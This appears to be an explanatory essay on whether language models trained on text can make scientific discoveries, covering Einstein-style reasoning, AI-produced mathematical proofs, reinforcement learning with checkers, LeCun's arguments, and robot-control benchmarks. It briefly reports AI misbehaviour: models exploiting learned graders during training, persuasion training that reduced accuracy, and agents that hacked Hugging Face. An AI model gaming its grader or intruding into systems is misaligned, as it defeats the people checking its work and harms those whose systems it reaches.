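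The argument about induction is good, and it applies especially to text-only training. As with the list of primes, training hardly rewards a model for an insight that improves its predictions only in rare places. But besides measurements, a corpus of physics contains physicists' arguments about what doesn't fit together, such as the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and electromagnetic fields, which don't. Zahavy himself thinks that a language model could find such contradictions.

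The argument about sensation is weaker. The elevator thought experiment works just as well in words. If someone releases a hammer and a feather from the same height in an elevator accelerating upwards, the floor reaches both at the same moment, and a reader can work this out without feeling anything. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that is evidence about how Einstein did it and doesn't show that there is no other way.

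Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity bends light. A model trained on everything written by the end of 1911 would have both papers in its training data. Between then and 1915, Einstein mainly had to find the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly manage. So a model might pass Hassabis's test without making Zahavy's jump. To test for the jump, researchers would have to use only text from before 1907. Hla's model meets that condition, but he gave it the elevator in the prompt, so we can't tell from its failure whether it could have thought of the elevator itself.

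Zahavy's other evidence is either outdated or was weak from the start. He doubts that models which struggle to work out the rules of arithmetic could invent new physics, but AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. He also cites the orbit model that failed to find Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues traced much of that failure to the way the model received its data. Finally, he says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the leap from a few observations to an explanation, though without the physical imagination. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version in November 2026. That result is evidence against Zahavy's claims about language models in general, but not against his claims about text-only models.

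Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study, takes a position in between. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress, because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search through possibilities. But it was combining ideas already in the mathematical literature, which he thinks is different from what Einstein did. He suggests judging such systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, in addition to how accurately they predict.

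This seems more accurate than calling language models "structurally incapable" of invention. Zahavy has shown that ordinary prediction does little to reward a model for searching for a theory like Einstein's, but not that a model can't find one if it searches.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's essay "That Alien Message" (2008) argues that a mind far beyond ours could learn a great deal from very little evidence. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more likely.

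If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the first frame shows the apple just as it starts to fall, the first three frames will show it 0, 5.4 and 21.8 millimetres below its starting point. Constant acceleration fits these numbers, but so does a rule in which the apple's speed is proportional to its distance from a fixed point just above where it started, which is similar to a rule Galileo believed for a while. In the fourth frame, the apple would be at 49 millimetres under the first rule and 71 under the second. Nobody can tell from three frames which rule is right, because any formula flexible enough to pass through three points will fit them.

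Newton's and Einstein's theories are much harder to tell apart, because near the Earth's surface they differ by about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of 21.8 millimetres, the difference is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, since the difference would look like very slightly stronger gravity.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal examined Yudkowsky's claim in 2023 and argued that far too many theories fit such footage for it to single out general relativity. That is right, however intelligent the observer. A smarter observer would learn more from the shadows, the colours and the grass in the background, but no observer can tell from the footage alone which of two theories is true if both predict the same images. Cheng and Cotterell's listeners likewise couldn't tell two meanings apart when both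 were expressed in the same words.

Yudkowsky's sentence may still be literally true. A mind with unlimited computing power could list every theory short enough to write down, and the list would include general relativity. It would also include an enormous number of false theories that fit the frames equally well, and the mind would have no reason to act on general relativity rather than on one of those. Using the apple to argue that a superintelligence could skip experiments requires the much stronger claim that it would know which theory is true.

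The objection doesn't apply to a model trained on the text of 1911. By then physicists had tested whether the Earth's motion changes the measured speed of light and compared how gravity pulls on different materials. Astronomers had also found that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for that drift without an extra planet. Text of that period therefore contains evidence, collected by astronomers over decades, that favours Einstein's theory over Newton's.

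## Mathematics and puzzles: what reinforcement learning adds to text

In November 2026, AI systems settled two questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI proved exactly how fast the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size. Nobody had written down either proof before, so the systems can't have memorised them. This refuted the claim that language models only repeat known mathematics. But neither system learned from text alone, so what the proofs show about training on text depends on what the later training added.

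### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these rates gives an estimate, Li(x), of π(x), the number of primes up to x. Bernhard Riemann wrote about the zeros of a certain function, but his hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of this estimate:

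|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × ln x

Here C is some constant, and the bound must hold for every x of 2 or more. For x = 1 billion, the estimate is off by about 1,700 out of nearly 51 million primes. Computers can check individual values of x, but only a proof can show that the bound holds for all of them.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). He said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude coordinated about 60 subordinate agents, wrote 31 million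 tokens, and improved a related bound after a day and a half.

Much of the material came from human writing. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It would take a second attempt, without Alpöge, to find out how far Claude would have got alone.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step, instead of publishing a readable paper. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The Lean proof took 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

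A Lean proof can still mislead, especially if an AI wrote it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out the tests such code has to pass. The code must compile, prove the intended theorem, and not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, and the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ruled out all four problems within a day. The statement came from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these checkers have been proven unable to accept a false proof.

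Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result on university computers. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made with Claude, and six kernels accepted it. Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

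### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. If you cut each matrix into four blocks, this method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks makes the work grow by a factor of 7 instead of 8 each time n doubles, so the total is about n^2.81 operations, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

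Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that methods for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024 mathematicians had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in early October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and that several human mathematicians soon proved it again in their own ways. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote the argument up for human readers. On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no lower exponent is possible.

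The second proof surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more. It established a lower bound, which is harder than finding a faster method because it has to rule out every possible one. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

The proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

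People seem to have contributed much less to OpenAI's October results than to the Riemann proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems for the release and published results on 372 of them, 63% of which it counted as full solutions. The model failed on about nine problems in ten. Quanta reported that most of the results each came from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained.

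The Lean version proves that ω is exactly 9/4. It covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, and Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent, at least over infinite number systems. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of the whole proof, which two independent kernels accepted on 5 December. The paper's more precise claim, that every n requires at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, is not yet in Lean. Whether a claim has a Lean proof matters because OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had one.

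The value of 9/4 also contradicts what many experts expected. The chess models described earlier outplayed the players they learned from by choosing the move those players favoured most. A model that chose the most popular answer to this question would have answered 2.

### How a model learns from a checker

Anthropic and OpenAI keep most details of their training secret, so the best public example of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is an older and weaker model. The Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 and in more detail in *Nature* that September. The company started from a base model and applied nothing but this kind of training, without first showing the model any worked solutions. One round went like this:

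1. The training program picked a problem whose answer a program could check, mostly from mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. The checker compared each answer with the correct one, or ran the code. It ignored the reasoning, apart from a small rule about where to put it.
4. The training program compared each attempt's reward with the average of the 16.
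5. It adjusted the parameters to make every token of the better attempts slightly more likely and every token of the worse ones slightly less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer therefore counts for more on a problem the model usually gets wrong than on one it usually solves.

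DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of updates with 32 problems each. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the share of correct first attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and started again when something looked wrong. Nobody had written examples of this for the training. (It also mixed English and Chinese in ways that made its reasoning hard to read, since nothing in the reward discouraged that.)

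But Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that even before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model wrote passages in which it stopped to reconsider. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their reasoning.

Because of this formula, reinforcement learning depends heavily on the base model. If all 16 attempts are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt produces at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. A network with random parameters would write gibberish and practically never earn a reward.

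In simpler settings, a system can learn a skill from rewards without any human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became stronger than the best chess programs of the time. Even random play sometimes wins a game of chess, so AlphaZero had rewards to learn from at the start. Random text is almost never a proof, so language models need pretraining before they can learn from rewards.

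### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates ability or merely brings out what pretraining left in the model. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

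A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. So a model that seems unable to solve a problem when given one attempt may still have the ability, in the sense that someone with a way to check answers could find a correct one by having it try many times.

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, model A has a 5% chance of solving each one. Model B has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

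| Attempts per problem | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Almost everyone would rather use model B, but model A can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts.

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported a comparison of base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. They tested both on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that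 the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Results at large values of k are hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being correct at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues did find valid solutions when they read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and code rarely passes its tests by luck. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a mathematical answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct, the reward-trained model stayed ahead even at large k.

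It makes sense to ask whether an answer is "already in" a base model only with a limit on the number of attempts, and the conclusion can change with the limit. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would write any proof that exists.

Other researchers replied that the models Yue and colleagues tested hadn't trained for long enough. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model nearly always solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, training did not widen the range of problems it could solve. However, the starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the finished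 product related to R1-Zero, so the experiment doesn't show what rewards add to a true base model.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the web could not contain problems about them. They taught a model what each function does, then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. Afterwards the model could handle chains of three or more functions, which it had hardly ever managed before. Practice with single functions didn't have this effect. The model had learned from the rewards to combine skills, which is at least part of what people mean by a new ability.

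A December 2025 study by Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University largely reconciles these findings. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if it trained on problems just beyond its reach. The model learned little from problems that it could already solve or that were far too hard. It also needed at least a little exposure during pretraining to the kind of situation a problem described.

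If that holds for large models, training can improve a model far beyond its initial abilities, because learning to solve some problems lets it learn to solve harder ones. Yue and colleagues would then be right about many training runs of early 2025, but would not have found a general limit.

The distinction between adding a new skill and making an old one more reliable matters less for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and the model cannot repair a wrong one. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 13% of attempts. Training that produced this improvement would turn a proof that was practically impossible to get from the base model into one that takes about eight attempts on average. This can still fairly be described as making an old skill more reliable, since the base model usually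 got each step right.

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from finished systems. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed that later training can raise capability while pretraining loss stays the same, but it didn't show how often the base model would have succeeded with many attempts. OpenAI could test this for its new theorems by running the underlying base model many times on the same 4,000 problems and checking the proofs with Lean. But the proofs are so long that even a million failed attempts wouldn't settle whether the base model could produce them.

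### Games without instructions

Models have read so much mathematics that their results there may not show how well they handle unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests this ability. The games come without instructions. A player gets a grid of coloured cells, tries out moves, and has to work out from the changes how the game works and how to win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

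According to ARC Prize, at launch people could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

These scores refute the claim that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The source of the improvement is less clear, because pretraining also got better during those eight months, and developers could have their models practise on similar games once the format was public. The difference between 70.3% and 100% shows how much depends on the software around the model. That software might just keep better notes of past moves, or it might contain hints about how such games work, in which case some of the credit belongs to the engineers.

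The games are unfamiliar, but they have a checker. Completing a level moves the system on to the next one, so it learns immediately that it has succeeded. It can also try a move to see what happens, which none of the text predictors in the earlier sections could do.

### What the proofs say about text

The proofs are strong evidence that a system can do original mathematics by reading and writing symbols, without a body or any experience of counting physical objects. Claude and OpenAI's models have also learned from images, which could in principle have helped them. R1-Zero, whose base model learned only from text and code, shows on a smaller scale that a model can get much better at mathematics without images.

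These results are not evidence that text-only training would have been enough, since even R1-Zero learned from millions of verdicts from a checker. OpenAI links its mathematical results to a falling pretraining loss, which gives some support for crediting pretraining, but the models that produced those results had also gone through later training.

These results therefore don't refute claims that training on text alone can't produce certain capabilities. But hardly anyone now builds systems trained on text alone, so those claims can't support a forecast about actual AI systems.

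### Fields without a checker

In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky argued from the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Some AI development meets that condition, since a developer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss or a rewritten program runs faster. Cybersecurity meets it too, because a program can check whether an attack gained access to a computer. But the proof is evidence only about mathematics, and parts of a research project are hard to test, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work.

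Persuasion is harder to train this way, because only people can show whether an argument persuaded them. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million graded attempts, while one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, had nearly 77,000 participants. At one verdict per person, they would supply less than 2% of the grades for such a training run. Even so, the researchers found that post-training could make models up to 51% more persuasive. In one method, they trained a second model on the conversations to predict which reply would persuade people most, then used it to choose the replies. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

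A shortage of data on whether persuasion works might not protect people for long. A company with hundreds of millions of users could record whether people buy what its chatbot recommends, and collect 5 million results in a day. Training on those results would teach the model to sell things, a skill that differs from changing someone's politics but probably overlaps with it.

When people aren't available, developers can also use a model that imitates them or a grader that follows a written rubric. The trained model then learns whatever scores well with the substitute, including tricks that wouldn't work on a person. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero to reason because it had found that models exploit them in long training runs.

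In real-world strategy, results come late and each situation happens only once. A government that wins a trade dispute can't replay it 16 times to see which decision made the difference. Games avoid this problem because they have exact rules and a clear winner. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program trained through self-play, ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. A system could practise on simulated wars or markets in the same way, but it would learn to win in the simulation, so its plans would be only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how people behave.

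General skills may still carry over, since checking one's work and dropping a bad approach are useful in planning a campaign as well as in proving a theorem. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that had been given extra training in mathematics. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually improved at other tasks too, while those trained on written solutions often got worse at them. But the researchers could measure improvement only on tasks with answers they could grade, such as programming and science questions. It is much harder to find out how much better such a model becomes at judging what a rival government will do, because those judgments are hard to grade, which also makes them hard to train.

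## LeCun's byte count, and language models in charge of robots

Yann LeCun thinks skill with symbols makes AI look smarter than it is. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, then left to found AMI Labs, which builds AI that learns from video and other sensor data. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

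LeCun's simplest argument compares the amount of text a language model trains on with the amount of visual data a young child takes in. He repeated it in an interview clip that the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in November 2026. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

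text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's figures have changed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the text at 20 terabytes, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. A blog post, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, quotes him using one megabyte a second. The current figure is the most plausible of the three, or close to it, since Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second,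 or 2.5 megabytes for two eyes. LeCun's figures now give the child and the model roughly equal amounts of data, but he draws the same conclusion as he did when they gave the child 50 times as much, so the conclusion can't depend much on the numbers.

### What the bytes leave out

A baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by this count, as much data as 12,000 novels, but most of it is the same image repeated. Text is also repetitive, but much less so.

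LeCun accepts that visual data is highly redundant, but he replied in a 2024 post that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He is right that a system would learn nothing from a stream of random bytes, which has no redundancy. But if redundancy can be useful or useless, we can't tell from the number of bytes how much a system can learn from them.

The comparison also reverses if we count words. A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, according to figures in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). The small language model in that study read about 230 billion, and still got only 74% on a grammar test where guessing gives about half. Children may need so few words because they have seen and handled the things the words are about, as LeCun would expect, or because evolution has given them a brain that learns language easily. We can't tell which from the word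 count or the byte count.

People who are blind from birth receive almost none of the 115 terabytes, yet they become as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun answered in the same post that people can do without sight, and even without hearing, but not without touch, which also carries a lot of data. That may be true, but it means abandoning the calculation, which covered only the optic nerve. His remaining claim is that a mind needs some kind of direct contact with the world.

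Text is also unusual data, because it records much of what people have already learned by seeing and touching things. A toddler might have to drop many cups to learn which materials break, while a reader can learn from one sentence that china breaks and steel doesn't. As the octopus debate showed, such sentences carry a good deal of information about the world even for a reader who has never seen a cup. Text also covers things that no child sees, such as bacteria. But people seldom write down what everybody knows, such as how to tighten your grip when a wet glass starts to slip. So LeCun has good grounds for saying that text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies, but the byte count doesn't show that human-level intelligence requires that knowledge.

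### Predicting what a camera will see

LeCun's second argument applies to more than text. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability because the list is finite, but there is no such list for video. Even a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁷.

A program that can't list the possibilities may instead produce a single best guess, which goes wrong when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or +1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between guess and outcome. The penalty for guessing +1 is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. The penalty for guessing 0 is always 1, so training favours that guess, although the ball never ends up there. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, which reports on a talk LeCun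 gave in Paris, describes how such averages look like a blur across a whole picture.

LeCun's alternative is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network turns the current scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for the next scene. The system can leave out details it can't predict, such as where each drop lands when a bottle falls, and keep the fact that the bottle falls. JEPA is the basis for what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system is considering. A robot could use one to compare several actions before trying any.

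There is some evidence that this works. In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, LeCun among them, trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. These are simple tasks, and the researchers gave the system pictures of the goal.

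The orbit experiments also give some support to the argument about noisy data, because a model learned much better from ordinary numbers than from coordinates cut into tokens. But the argument doesn't rule out other methods. Modern video generators avoid the blur by choosing one possible continuation instead of averaging them all. Current language models learn from images as well as text, so experiments are needed to find out whether they can handle the physical world.

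### From passing the butter to fetching a ball

All the models in the following experiments had learned from images and gone through post-training. Their successes therefore can't refute LeCun's claim about text alone, though they can refute his broader claim that systems of this type are helpless in the physical world.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs tested whether a model could run a household robot on tasks that required no dexterity. The robot had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner, but no arms. The model chose commands such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or messaging someone. Each model tried six tasks related to delivering butter, five times each. Three people also steered the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

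The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were, which every model failed to do on every attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models did so in 10% of attempts, and Grok 4 once headed back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. The people did so in only two thirds of theirs.

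The robot had no hands, so poor manual dexterity can't explain these results. Some of the failures were spatial, as when models planned straight routes through walls. Others look more like poor judgment about what the task required, and a clearer instruction to wait might have prevented one of them.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) instead measured how much Claude helped people operate a robot. Eight employees with little or no robotics experience formed two teams of four, and each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team needed about half the time. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the dog's sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. With only two teams, much of the difference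 could be due to who was on them.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in that experiment, couldn't do the tasks alone. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 try in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without.

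Opus still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People steering the dog by hand had fetched the ball by watching it drift and correcting their next push, although neither human team had written a program that could do it. The tasks Opus did quickly were mostly programming, for which online manuals and code are good preparation.

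### Direct control

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a robot's movement the model had to control in *Claude plays robotics*. When models moved a simulated robot arm step by step in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts. None of them got a humanoid robot to stand up. The researchers had paused the simulation while waiting for each command, because a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models could give only one every few seconds.

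Two months later, a newer model did far better at controlling arms. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two simulated arms in 42 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra saw the scene through three cameras and chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra had no extra training for the tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 robot-control models on the public ranking, the best of which averaged 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same setup.

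The average hides very large differences between tasks.

| Task | Astra | Best robot-control model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Stack blocks as described in words | 40% | 3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Astra identified the right action far more often than it could carry it out. In the mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never finished the task. When it built towers, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

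Astra's lead also slightly overstates its advantage. Astra received a written description of each task and how it was scored, which the robot-control models did not. The simulation also spared it the consequences of unsafe movements, which Zhang and colleagues report damaged equipment in tests on real hardware. *VICTR* (2026) describes a small trial on real robot arms with a similar outcome. Astra reasoned and planned well, but models built for robots were still better at the physical part.

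### What recorded actions add

Most of those robot-control models are vision-language-action models. Their developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, then train it on recordings that pair camera images with a robot's movements. Google's RT-2, an early example from 2023, used about 130,000 recordings made by people steering robots. It wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers, dividing each direction of movement into 256 steps, so it could predict movements as it predicted words. Some later models, such as π0, have a separate part that produces smooth movements, which fits LeCun's view that tokens are a poor format for continuous data.

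The recordings supply information that text mostly lacks, such as how far to close a gripper or what a cup does when a hand pushes it. But they are expensive to collect, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that models trained on them generalise poorly to new tasks and surroundings. Learning from the web helps models generalise. When Google's researchers trained a version of RT-2 on robot recordings alone, starting from random parameters, it did very badly on unfamiliar tasks. Versions that had first learned from web text and images did much better.

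In Berman and colleagues' tests, language models did far better at moving objects when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they moved the robot arm themselves. But the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the supervisor overruled good movements. The strongest supervisors helped only with tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do by itself.

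These results don't show exactly how much text contributed, because the web data included pictures and nobody has run these tests on a model with the same training but no images. They also don't show which part of the training accounts for the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.9% to Astra's 22.5%. The scores are consistent with text supplying much of the knowledge of what to do (digits, instructions, the rules of mahjong) and very little of the skill to do it, but they don't fit the word "helpless".

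### Taxis, housework and cats

In Paris, LeCun supported his case by pointing out that there are still no Level 5 self-driving cars, no domestic robots and no machine that can match a ten-year-old or even a house cat.

The first example is correct but narrow. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, and no such car exists. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel in certain cities, which is Level 4. Fortune reported in November 2026 that they were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that LeCun says such systems don't understand. The taxis learned largely from sensor data and driving, so they are poor evidence about what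 a model can or can't learn from text.

The other examples hold up better. No robot can be left to do the housework in an ordinary home, and none moves like a cat. Forecasts about household robots have been wrong for decades. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) recall a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But a list of things machines can't do yet is weak support for "never", especially when scores on some robot tasks rose 25-fold from one model to another.

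### How much physical skill danger requires

If LeCun is right and language models stay clumsy for a long time, that would protect us from some kinds of harm more than others.

AI agents can do harm without a body, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blames such incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed containment, and calls them totally preventable. He may be right about the cause, but his remark at Brown that agents unable to predict the results of their actions might be dangerous also applies here.

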